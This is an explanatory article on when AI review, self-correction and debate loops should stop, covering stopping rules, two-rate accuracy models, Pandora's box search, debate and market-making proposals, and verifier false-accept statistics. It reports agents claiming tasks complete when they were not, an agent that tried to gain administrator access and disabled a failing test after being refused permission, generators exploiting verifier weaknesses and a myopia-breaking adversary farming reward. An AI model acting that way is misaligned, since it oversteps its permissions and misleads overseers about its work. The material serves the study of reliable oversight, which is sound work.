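# When AI Review and Self-Correction Loops Should Stop

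## How review loops work and how they end

In a review loop, an AI system produces a piece of work, then checks and revises it over several rounds. Each round consists of a draft or an argument, a check of it, and a decision to stop or go on. The condition that ends the loop is its stopping rule. Developers use such loops to write and review software, improve documents, search for mathematical proofs and produce training data for other models. In *Loop engineering*, the team behind Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, defines loops as agents (language models that act through tools over many steps) "repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met".

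### One task and four roles

Suppose a city office wants a 200-word summary of a long report on its flood pumps. One model, the writer, produces a draft. A critic compares the draft with the report and lists faults, such as a missing main finding or an opening that is too long. The writer revises the draft, and a judge decides whether it is good enough to pass. A single model often acts as both critic and judge, and sometimes as the writer too.

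The fourth role is an outside check, a source of feedback that does not depend on a model's opinion. For the summary, a short script could count the words and confirm that every number also appears in the report. Programmers have test suites and compilers, and mathematicians have proof checkers, which verify each step of a formal proof.

In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) ranks checks by rigour on five levels. Deterministic tests come first, then rules applied to the text, then slow results from real use, then a model scoring against a rubric. A human checkpoint comes last because Macedo counts it as supervision rather than automated verification. Even a rigorous check can miss important problems. For example, a script that checks only the numbers in a summary would pass one that had the right numbers but left out every important finding.

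### Self-revision, debate and review by others

In the simplest review loop, a model criticises and revises its own draft. In Self-Refine, an early method of this kind, the model can end the loop with a set phrase. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used self-revision to make training data. They gave a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then asked it to criticise each answer against a written principle and rewrite the answer. They repeated the critique and revision with principles drawn at random, and trained a model on the final revisions.

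In debate, two or more models argue against each other before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the researchers treat as a question for experiment.

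An example from Irving and colleagues shows why a debate should not end when the judge feels sure. One debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who ended the debate as soon as they felt certain could have picked Bali, Alaska or Bali again, depending on the turn. Irving and colleagues would let the debate run until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Later experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gave judges only limited access to the source text and asked them for probabilities, so that a judge who had learned little could express low confidence. Some systems have no judge and stop when the models agree.

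In the remaining form, an agent does the work and another agent or a test suite reviews it. Two systems for mathematics use different kinds of reviewer. In *Bolzano* (2026), several provers work in parallel and a verifier criticises their output. The verifier is another language model, so the results remain candidates until a person or a formal system checks them. The verifier in *Ax-Prover* (2025) compiles the proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. It accepts a proof only if it compiles without errors and contains no placeholders for missing steps. The prover can also use Lean, but the separate check is necessary because the prover sometimes runs out of steps or stops while errors remain.

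### When the loop's acceptance replaces a person's

People cannot check everything that AI systems produce, so in 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Bai and colleagues called the wider aim "scaling supervision" and warned that it automates decisions further and may obscure them.

The same shortage now affects ordinary engineering. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that the volume of machine-written code soon exceeds what people can review thoroughly. At OpenAI, where they work, a model reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code). They warn that over-reliance is a serious risk because teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Anthropic's review tool, described in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, leaves approval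 to a person. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes agents that both review and merge some code. People still approve the most critical code and check a risk-weighted sample of the automated approvals, but the rest is merged on the review loop's approval alone.

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) formalizes the difficulty. In round *t*, a generator proposes a candidate *X*ₜ and a verifier returns a score *S*ₜ. The true label *Y*ₜ, which is 1 for acceptable work and 0 otherwise, is unobserved, so a stopping rule can use the scores but not the labels. A false accept occurs when the verifier passes a candidate whose true label is 0. False accepts can build up over repeated rounds, even if the verifier is reliable on single queries, because the generator adapts to earlier verdicts and may find candidates that exploit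 the verifier's weaknesses.

### The same summary under four stopping rules

The four common stopping rules use different signals. The table gives illustrative figures for the flood-pump summary over five rounds. According to the report, 14 pumps failed inspection.

| Round | State of the draft | Change from previous draft | Estimated chance it is right | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main finding missing | – | 0.55 | Revise |
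| 2 | Complete and correct, but stiff | 0.30 | 0.80 | Revise |
| 3 | Smoother; now gives 40 failed pumps | 0.08 | 0.88 | Revise |
| 4 | Shorter opening; still 40 | 0.03 | 0.93 | Accept |
| 5 | One word changed; still 40 | 0.01 | 0.94 | Accept |

**Round cap.** A cap of three rounds ends the loop at draft 3, even though that draft contains the wrong number, because the rule depends only on the round count. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, objects that a cap uses extra rounds on easy questions that were finished early and cuts off hard ones before they are finished. However, a cap always ends the loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists caps or similar limits in several widely used agent frameworks, and traces endless loops to feedback paths that no effective limit covers.

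The **convergence test** stops the loop when successive drafts barely differ. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) notes that waiting for identical text would be too strict, so Shrivastava compares meanings. A small model turns each draft into a list of numbers *e*ₜ, called an embedding, and the distance between successive drafts is *d*ₜ = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁). The loop stops when *d*ₜ stays below 0.06 for two consecutive rounds, which happens at round 5 in the table.

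The error survives because the distance measures change, not correctness. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* describes repeated revision as a drift towards text that the model prefers, which can include fluent mistakes. The distance is also small when the writer is stuck. The telescope-proposal reviewer in *AstroReview* (2025) stops after three rounds, or earlier if two drafts have a similarity above 0.90 and their scores differ by less than one point. Its designers added the similarity test partly because the writer sometimes responded to criticism with near-duplicate edits. But such edits raise the similarity and leave the score unchanged, so the combined test can still end the loop when the writer is stuck.

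**Confidence threshold.** With the threshold at 0.90, the loop stops at draft 4. The probability estimate may come from the model itself, from agreement among repeated answers, or from a judge. The rule provides no way to check whether the estimate is calibrated, meaning that work rated at 90% is right about nine times in ten. In the table, the estimate rises as the prose improves, even though the summary gets worse. A related rule, used in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), puts the threshold on a quality score and stops the loop when the expected gain from continuing no longer covers the cost.

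Under **judge approval**, the loop also ends at draft 4, because the judge accepts it. This rule depends on what the judge looks for. In a worked example from *Loop template workflow agent*, part of Google's agent-building toolkit ADK, a critic must answer "No major issues found." once a story has four sentences, a beginning, middle and end, and one descriptive detail, so a dull story can pass.

A judge can also reject a solution that already works. The sample code in Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) repeats until an evaluator returns "PASS", with no limit on the number of rounds. In its demonstration, the evaluator rates the first program's core algorithm as correct and efficient but sends the program back for error handling, type hints and documentation. The /goal commands in coding agents use a similar evaluator but also limit the number of turns.

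All four rules returned a wrong summary, although draft 2 was right. The number-checking script would have caught the error in round 3, as long as the figure 40 appeared nowhere else in the report, but alone it would have passed draft 1.

### A loop that combines the rules

Practical systems therefore use several conditions at once. Shrivastava's halting function tests, in order, for the critic's approval, convergence, a round with no gain in quality, and a cap that no setting can disable. The version below adds an outside check and records the best draft.

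```
notes, previous, best, still = none, none, none, 0

for round = 1 to 6:                                  # round cap
    draft = writer(task, previous, notes)
    passed = outside_check(draft)
    verdict, p = judge(draft)                        # p: estimated chance it is right
    if passed and (best is none or p > best.p):
        best = (draft, p)

    if passed and verdict == "accept":               # judge approval
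        return draft, "approved"
    if passed and p >= 0.90:                         # confidence threshold
        return draft, "confident"

    if previous exists and distance(draft, previous) < 0.06:
        still = still + 1
    else:
        still = 0
    if still == 2:                                   # convergence test
        return unfinished(best, "stalled")

    previous = draft
    notes = critic(draft)

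return unfinished(best, "out of rounds")
```

Of the five drafts in the table, this loop blocks drafts 3 to 5 at the outside check. It stalls in round 5 and passes draft 2 to the routine for unfinished work. In live use, the critic's notes could include the failed check, and the writer might then correct the number.

The code treats convergence as a stall, whereas Shrivastava's loop returns a converged draft as its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes the stricter view that a loop ends successfully only when a verifier confirms the goal has been met. It treats a lack of progress as a reason to save the state and hand over control.

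### When to stop, what to return and what to do without success

Deciding when a loop ends is separate from deciding which draft to return, although many programs treat the two as one decision. Anthropic's evaluator code returns the last draft, which is the one that passed. In ADK's example, each revision overwrites the one before, so if the cap ends the loop, the program can't return an earlier, better version. Hammar and colleagues keep the best-scoring program so far, so a poor revision costs them money but doesn't make the final result worse.

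Shrivastava illustrates the difference by tracing one question through the loop: whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The quality score fell from 0.64 in round 3 to 0.62 in round 4. The convergence test was met in round 4, so the loop returned that round's draft. A drop that small may be noise in the scoring.

Returning the best draft requires a judge to rank the drafts. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a case study of advice for Japanese rice growers, compared models' rankings with those of human experts. The best model judge placed the peak within one round of where the experts placed it in 87.5% of the score series. The worst, which was the model that had written the advice, did so in 12.5%. Researchers can avoid this problem with oracle stopping, which uses the correct answer to choose the round or the draft,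 but a deployed system doesn't have the correct answer.

A loop that ends without success can return its best attempt, refuse to return anything, or hand the task to a person. OpenAI's toolkit for agents raises an error at the turn limit, which leaves the choice to the surrounding program. Macedo wants every loop to label its ending as success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted, and never to count an exhausted budget as success. If the flood-pump loop returned draft 2 without its "stalled" label, the city office could not tell whether the draft had been approved.

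In a useful handover, the agent explains why it stopped and what it needs to continue. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents a tool that ends the run and files a ticket for a person. The ticket describes the obstacle, the evidence for it, the attempts at recovery, the help the agent needs and the point at which work can resume.

### Stopping too early and going on too long

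Premature stopping means ending before the task is done, or before the system has made reasonable attempts at it. In a simulated telecom help desk described in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), the task required a connection of at least 200 megabits per second, but the model reported the job complete when the measured speed was 27.5. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent called its finish command with required work still open. Only 219 reached the action limit, so a higher limit could have helped only a minority.

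Over-persistence means continuing after the evidence shows that further rounds cannot succeed. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that had to fix a bug in a folder it had no permission to change. By the fifth step it had been refused an edit, checked who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions. It then retried the edit, tried to get administrator access and disabled the failing test, and stopped only when its budget ran out. Continuing after the work is complete is a different fault, which *DIG to Heal* (2026) lists as missing termination.

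A step count alone cannot show whether an agent stopped too early or persisted too long. Some of the faults that Chen and colleagues planted clear after a retry or two, so an agent that asks for help at the first error has stopped too soon. For each run with a lasting obstacle, they therefore mark the step at which the agent has enough evidence to recognise the obstacle, and judge what the agent does after that.

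## What theory says about the value of another round

A round of review can repair a wrong draft, but it can also spoil a right one. The simplest model of a review loop follows both effects. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct before a round, *c* the chance that a correct answer survives the round, and *w* the chance that the round repairs a wrong one. The share correct afterwards is

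*a*′ = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*w*

If the rates stay the same, repeated rounds take accuracy towards a limit that does not depend on where it began:

*L* = *w* / (1 − *c* + *w*)

Each round multiplies the gap between current accuracy and *L* by *c* − *w*, so after *t* rounds accuracy is *L* − (*c* − *w*)ᵗ(*L* − *a*₀), where *a*₀ is the starting accuracy.

If a writer gets 80 of 100 answers right, then with *c* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.10, the first round on average spoils four correct answers and repairs two wrong ones, which leaves 78 right. With *c* = 0.98 and *w* = 0.20, it spoils 1.6 and repairs four, which leaves 82.4. The third row of the table uses the same rates as the first but starts with a weaker writer.

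| Rates | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.95, *w* = 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.780 | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| *c* = 0.98, *w* = 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.824 | 0.843 | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| *c* = 0.95, *w* = 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.546 | 0.593 | 0.634 | 0.667 |

The same reviewing process harms the stronger writer and helps the weaker one. A round raises accuracy only if repairs outnumber losses, which means

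*w* / (1 − *c*) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

At 80% accuracy, another round raises accuracy only if its repair rate is more than four times the rate at which it spoils correct answers. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculates that this multiple rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a round that spoils more than one correct answer in 19 therefore lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same inequality as a stopping rule, running another round only while it holds. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that reasoning models already answer most questions correctly, so even a low rate of spoiling correct answers can cancel out a much higher repair rate.

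With constant rates and *c* greater than *w*, accuracy either rises every round or falls every round. Judged on accuracy alone, the loop in this model should therefore run indefinitely or not start. A cap on rounds makes sense only if rounds take time or money, or if the rates change. In the second row of the table, successive rounds add 2.4, 1.9, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.9 percentage points. If one point of accuracy is worth just the time and money a round takes, the loop should stop after four rounds.

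### How well the two-rate model holds

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the two rates as measures of self-correction, calling *c* the Confidence Level and *w* the Critique Score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo had *c* = 0.968 and *w* = 0.239. Those rates imply a limit of about 0.88, but the model started at 0.936, so revision lowered its accuracy.

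They also found that developers can't easily raise both rates through prompting. When they told a small Llama model to look for errors, its average repair rate across three tasks rose from 0.29 to 0.49, but the survival rate of its correct answers fell from 0.91 to 0.68. With those averages, the limit given by the formula falls from about 0.76 to 0.60, so a harsher critic can make a loop worse even though it catches more errors. A prompt that encouraged the model to trust its answers lowered the repair rate and raised the survival rate, which raised the limit slightly, to about 0.79.

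*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, gives the formula for many rounds. The researchers estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. However, the experiment suited the theory, because in each round the model received only its latest answer, not the history, and the prompt just asked the question again. The researchers did not test loops with outside feedback.

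The assumption of constant rates is the weak point, because some wrong answers are harder to repair than others. Suppose a loop never spoils a correct answer and starts with 100 wrong ones. Half are slips that each round repairs with probability 0.4, and half are errors the model can never repair. The first round repairs 20 answers, an average rate of 0.20. The 80 that remain include all 50 that the model can't repair, so the average rate falls to 0.15 in the second round and about 0.11 in the third. A forecast that kept the rate at 0.20 would predict that every answer is eventually repaired, but half never will be.

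Reitich tested the effect of this kind of variation. Language models solved arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, then solved them again after reading another model's worked solution. For one pairing of models, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy on the original mix of problems with an average error of 0.8 percentage points, about as well as separate rates for each level. When Reitich reweighted the results so that all the problems came from one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points for the single pair, compared with 3.8 for separate rates. A team that measures its rates on one set of tasks can't assume they hold for a harder set.

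Rates can also change from round to round. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in open-ended writing, models turned correct answers into wrong ones more often as revisions accumulated, while multiple-choice answers stayed stable. A falling *c* creates a best round at which to stop, which cannot exist when rates are constant. If the loop in the second row of the table reached 0.843 after two rounds and *c* then dropped to 0.90, a third round would lower accuracy to 0.79. The repair rate can fall too. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds that extra rounds added almost no information after the first revision.

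To apply the break-even test, a developer also has to log whether each answer was right before and after the round. Overall accuracy gives only the difference between the number of answers repaired and the number spoiled, and the test needs the rate of each. Reitich illustrates this with a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183. The round could have spoiled eight answers and repaired none, spoiled 17 and repaired all nine that were wrong, or done anything in between.

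### When another draft is worth its cost

The two-rate model follows only the latest draft, but a loop can also keep earlier ones. In the first row of the table, accuracy falls to 0.763 after two rounds, but by then the loop has produced at least one correct draft for 83.8% of the questions, because each round repairs a tenth of those it had never got right. The loss comes entirely from returning the wrong draft. A system that could recognise its best draft would gain from every round, and would only have to decide when the gain was too small to justify another.

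Economists had solved a version of that problem long before language models. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines a searcher, Pandora, facing closed boxes. Each contains an unknown reward drawn from a known distribution, and each costs a fee to open. Pandora may stop at any time and take the best reward found so far. Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation price, the reward in hand at which Pandora would be indifferent between stopping and opening that box. Without discounting for time, the reservation price *z* of a box with fee *k* and reward *X* satisfies

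*k* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

The right-hand side is the expected improvement over *z*. Pandora opens the box with the highest reservation price first and stops once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

When a loop writes a fresh draft each time, every draft has the same cost and the same range of likely quality. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and a draft costs as much as two quality points are worth. If the best draft so far has quality *z*, the next one beats it with probability (100 − *z*)/100, and by (100 − *z*)/2 on average when it does, so the expected gain from one more draft is (100 − *z*)²/200. This equals the cost at *z* = 80, so the loop should continue until a draft reaches 80, which takes five drafts on average. If a draft cost eight points, the cutoff would drop to 60.

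The boxes may also differ, as when a loop can either polish a draft or rewrite it. Weitzman's example has two ways to develop a cheaper production process. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7, but the best plan is to try omega first, because its reservation price is about 58 against 56 for alpha. If omega fails, alpha is still available, so omega's bad outcomes have little effect on the order. By the same reasoning, a loop might try a risky rewrite before a safe polish if it can still go back to the original draft.

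When the number of drafts is limited, the stopping rule depends on whether the searcher can go back to an earlier draft, an ability economists call recall. With recall, the cutoff in the example stays at 80 however many drafts remain, as lecture notes from Columbia University show by working backwards from the last draft. Without recall, the searcher must accept each draft as it comes or lose it. With one draft left, continuing is worth 50 − 2 = 48, so the searcher should accept any draft better than 48. The cutoff is about 60 with two drafts left and 66 with three, and it approaches 80 as the number grows. A loop that holds a draft of quality 70 with one attempt left should therefore try again if it can keep the 70, and stop if the next draft would overwrite it. Programs like the ADK example, in which each revision replaces the last, should accept lower-quality drafts as they approach the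 cap.

Weitzman's assumptions fit review loops imperfectly, and several later papers relax them one at a time.

- **Known distributions.** A developer rarely knows how good the next draft is likely to be. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies the rule to repeated drafts from one model whose distribution of quality is unknown. It notes that no stopping policy can stay within a fixed distance of the optimum for every possible distribution.
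- **Independent rewards.** A revision depends on the draft before it. *Markovian Pandora's box* (2025) treats boxes in a fixed sequence, each depending on the one before, and defines a reservation value that changes with what the previous box contained.
- **No deadlines.** *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) shows that Weitzman's order can do arbitrarily badly when options expire.

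The most serious objection to applying the Pandora's box model to review loops is that Pandora learns the exact reward when she opens a box, whereas a loop has only a judge's score. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring draft may therefore keep the one with the most inflated score.

### How many rounds a debate needs

Another round of debate can improve an answer, and it can also let the judge settle questions that were previously out of reach. Irving and colleagues made this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In their analogy, the human judge is replaced by an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

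| Statements before the ruling | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those the judge can answer alone | P |
| One | Those with evidence the judge can check | NP |
| Two | Those where one statement withstands every possible reply | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number, *n* | Those with *n* alternating claims and replies | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | Those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory | PSPACE |

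Their example is counting the prime numbers below a large limit, say 2²⁰, which is a little over a million. The first debater gives the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be too, and the second debater points to it. The first debater then divides that half in the same way. After 20 divisions only one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore settle a claim about a million numbers with some addition and a single test. A cap of ten divisions would leave the judge with a disputed range of 1,024 numbers and no further help.

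Some questions therefore can't be settled if the cap on rounds is too low, and the safe result is to admit that. Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater argue that the question can't be settled in the time available. In a board game with a limit of 100 moves, one player could claim that the game will run too long and then play to delay the end. If the opponent can't force a win within the limit, the claim stands. The judge must reward such claims only when the debater defends them successfully. Otherwise, debaters could claim that any question was undecidable.

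The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who is limited but never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. The main theoretical objection is that the debaters have unlimited power, an assumption that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls too strong. It notes that a later design, doubly-efficient debate, relaxes this assumption but solves a more limited class of problems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets out that design, in which the number of rounds depends on the length of the question and the verifier rules only after the last round.

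More rounds of debate may not correct a false belief that a human judge starts with, because a debate follows a single line of argument, which may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues propose checking whether a debate has run long enough by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If that opinion still changes with every new statement at the end of the debate, the method is not working.

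### Stopping when the judge's belief settles

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, makes that stability the stopping rule. One model, the predictor, estimates what a human judge will eventually believe. A second model, the adversary, looks for an argument that will move the judge as far as possible from that estimate. Suppose the predictor estimates that the judge will end up 70% sure a claim is true, and the adversary finds an argument that brings the judge down to 40%. The predictor revises its estimate, the adversary looks for another argument, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing. Hubinger would then discard the adversary and use the predictor alone.

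The name comes from prediction markets. If traders could profit by changing the judge's mind, the price would be stable only when no further argument could shift it. This rule is more demanding than checking whether drafts have stopped changing, because an opponent is trying to change the judge's mind. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has since adapted the idea to groups of language-model agents.

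The proposal requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each optimizes only its reward for the current step. An adversary that planned ahead could release its evidence in small pieces and collect a reward for each, so the loop would continue until the pieces ran out. Hubinger proposes using transparency tools to check for myopia, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work.

The simplest objection in the discussion below the proposal is that a belief can be stable and wrong. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every counterargument. Another commenter doubts that belief would settle at all. In the commenter's example, a judge estimates how many of a large number of tossed coins came up heads by counting the known heads and adding half of the unknown coins. Each coin that the adversary reveals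 moves this estimate by half a head. The adversary earns a reward at every step if it reveals coins one at a time, but nothing if the predictor already knows the total. Hubinger replies that a properly myopic adversary would take the predictor as given and would not do this.

Market making may also need more rounds than debate. Suppose the task is to add up *N* numbers and each argument can cover only two of them. A debate follows only the disputed branch, so its transcript grows with the logarithm of *N*. In market making, the judge has to reach the total from the arguments themselves, so the transcript grows in proportion to *N*. Hubinger answers that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller sums, which would remove the need for a long transcript. The commenter objects that the judge would then be trusting unchecked answers, and that wrong answers could support each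 other, with 8 − 5 = 2 justified by 2 + 5 = 8 and the reverse.

Some questions may take longer to settle than any training run allows. A commenter's example is asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question people have debated for centuries since. If the number of rounds were capped, the predictor would learn to forecast the judge's half-formed opinion at the cutoff. Hubinger intends the loop to run until belief converges, but says that nobody can yet predict how the trained model would handle a question that needs more time than any question it has seen.

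### Why debate may leave beliefs where they started

In many debates without a judge, several copies of a model read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that under certain conditions an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale during such a debate, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value.

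In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. Suppose five identical agents each hold a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. Each agent reads all five answers, including its own. On average three are right, which brings the weights to 6 and 4, and the probability is still 0.6. In a particular debate, the probability can rise or fall. If all five answers are wrong, it drops to 0.3, and the agents start the next round with that lower probability.

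As the weights accumulate over many rounds, each new set of answers moves the belief less, and the belief settles at a level that depends on chance in the early rounds. A convergence test would end this debate without showing whether the agents were right. Choi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debating models converged on common misconceptions.

Voting improves the result. If five agents are each right with probability 0.6 and answer independently, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they debate for one round first, the figure falls to 66.7%, because the agents have all read the same answers and tend to make the same mistakes. In this model, if each round costs anything, the best number of debate rounds is zero.

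In the two-rate model, the martingale is the break-even case, where repairs and losses cancel out. When Choi and colleagues fixed an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, a form of oracle stopping that sets *c* to 1, the debates improved markedly. As a practical substitute, they had agents keep an answer that matched the previous round's majority.

The theorem assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, although Choi and colleagues extend a version of the result to mixed groups. It also treats every answer as one unweighted vote, and critics focus on this assumption. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that real models also assess the arguments they read. If that assessment favours the truth even slightly, expected belief in the correct answer rises with each round, and the paper proposes training models to assess arguments this way. *Demystifying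 Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that state their confidence, as long as they are more confident when they are right. It also finds that a more diverse set of first answers improves the starting point, but that later rounds still neither help nor hurt on average.

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the theorem does not cover creative writing, where there is no fixed list of answers to count and quality varies by degree. Choi and colleagues had suggested extending their model to open-ended tasks by grouping similar responses. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the Choi theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate converges to the truth if it starts from a correct answer. The two proofs make different assumptions about how agents respond to each other. The value of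 another round therefore depends on whether the agents can tell a good argument from a bad one, which the number of agents who agree does not measure.

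## What happens statistically when work is checked until it passes

A loop that repeats until a judge accepts gives the judge another chance to make a mistake in every round. Take a task that the writer cannot solve, so that every draft is wrong, and a judge that accepts 5% of wrong drafts. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that a wrong draft has passed by round *n* is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Suppose every draft is wrong and a judge accepts each one with a 5% chance, independently of the others. The chance that it has accepted a wrong draft is 23% after 5 rounds, 40% after 10 and 64% after 20. The judge's error rate stays the same, but each round gives it another chance to err. To hold the total at 5% over 20 rounds, it could accept only about one wrong draft in 400.

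Repeating the check on a single draft has the opposite effect. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that taking a majority vote over independent checks of the same answer makes a verifier more reliable, and that a bound on its error falls exponentially with the number of checks. The theorem does not cover drawing new answers until one passes, which is a form of search.

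### Why late acceptances are the least reliable

Most batches mix tasks the writer can solve with tasks it can't. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, almost never solves 44 of 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 tasks, the writer solves half of them with probability 0.8 in each round and never solves the other half. The judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a task leaves the loop once the judge accepts its answer.

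| Round | Solvable tasks left at start | Unsolvable tasks left at start | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right in this round | Share right so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 360 | 30 | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 135 | 475 | 97 | 25 | 79% | 89% |
| 3 | 36 | 451 | 26 | 23 | 53% | 86% |
| 4 | 10 | 429 | 7 | 22 | 25% | 83% |
| 5 | 3 | 407 | 2 | 20 | 9% | 80% |

About 92% of the drafts accepted in round 1 are correct, but only about 9% of those accepted in round 5 are. By then nearly all the solvable tasks have passed, and almost all the drafts still being judged are wrong.

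A rule from *Odds Law* (2026) gives the same result. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the judge's true-accept rate divided by its false-accept rate, here 0.90/0.05 = 18. In round 1, the writer produces 400 right drafts and 600 wrong ones, so acceptance raises the odds from 2:3 to 12:1. In round 5, there are about two right drafts and 408 wrong ones, so the same factor raises the odds to only about 1:11.

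For any single task, an answer accepted in a later round is no less reliable than one accepted earlier. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this for independent attempts and a fixed check, and *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same formula. An accepted answer to one of the solvable tasks above is wrong 1.4% of the time in every round, and an accepted answer to an unsolvable task is always wrong. The decline in the table comes entirely from the changing mix of tasks, so the round number helps indicate whether an accepted answer is to a solvable or an unsolvable task. A person who reviewed only the 51 answers accepted in rounds 4 and 5 would see 42 of the 120 wrong ones.

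The best limit on rounds for this batch depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does compared with the benefit of a right one. If the two are equal, the harm and benefit of the third round roughly cancel out, and the fourth does more harm than good. If the harm is ten times the benefit, only the first round is worth running, and above 12 times the loop should not run at all. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which the limit is even lower. At a ratio of ten, the best number of samples is zero for almost all the language models it covers.

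### How correlated errors change the picture

These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. Suppose instead that the writer returns the same wrong answer every time and the judge always gives it the same verdict. Then 5% of unsolvable tasks pass in round 1 and no more pass later, so the total after 20 rounds is still 5%, not 64%. When errors tend to coincide, the chance that a wrong answer eventually passes grows more slowly. A writer that adapts to the judge's verdicts can make it grow faster.

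Correlation also makes a second check less useful. If the loop required two independent acceptances of each draft, a wrong draft would pass with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance of one passing within 20 rounds would fall from 64% to about 5%. If the second check always repeated the first verdict, that chance would stay at 64%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates what share of answers are right after passing several checks in a row. In the example, half the answers are right at the start, and each check passes all the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. After five independent checks, 99.8% of the surviving answers would be right. If two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the figure drops to 95.3%, because the wrong answers that pass the early checks are the ones most likely to pass the later ones.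 Assuming the checks are independent therefore understates the share of surviving answers that are wrong by a factor of 20.

If some wrong answers pass every check, no number of checks can remove them. With the same starting mix, if 5% of wrong answers pass every check, reliability can't rise above about 95.2%. Han's results come from a mathematical model and simulated data, but Iyengar found a similar pattern in the recorded verdicts of eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

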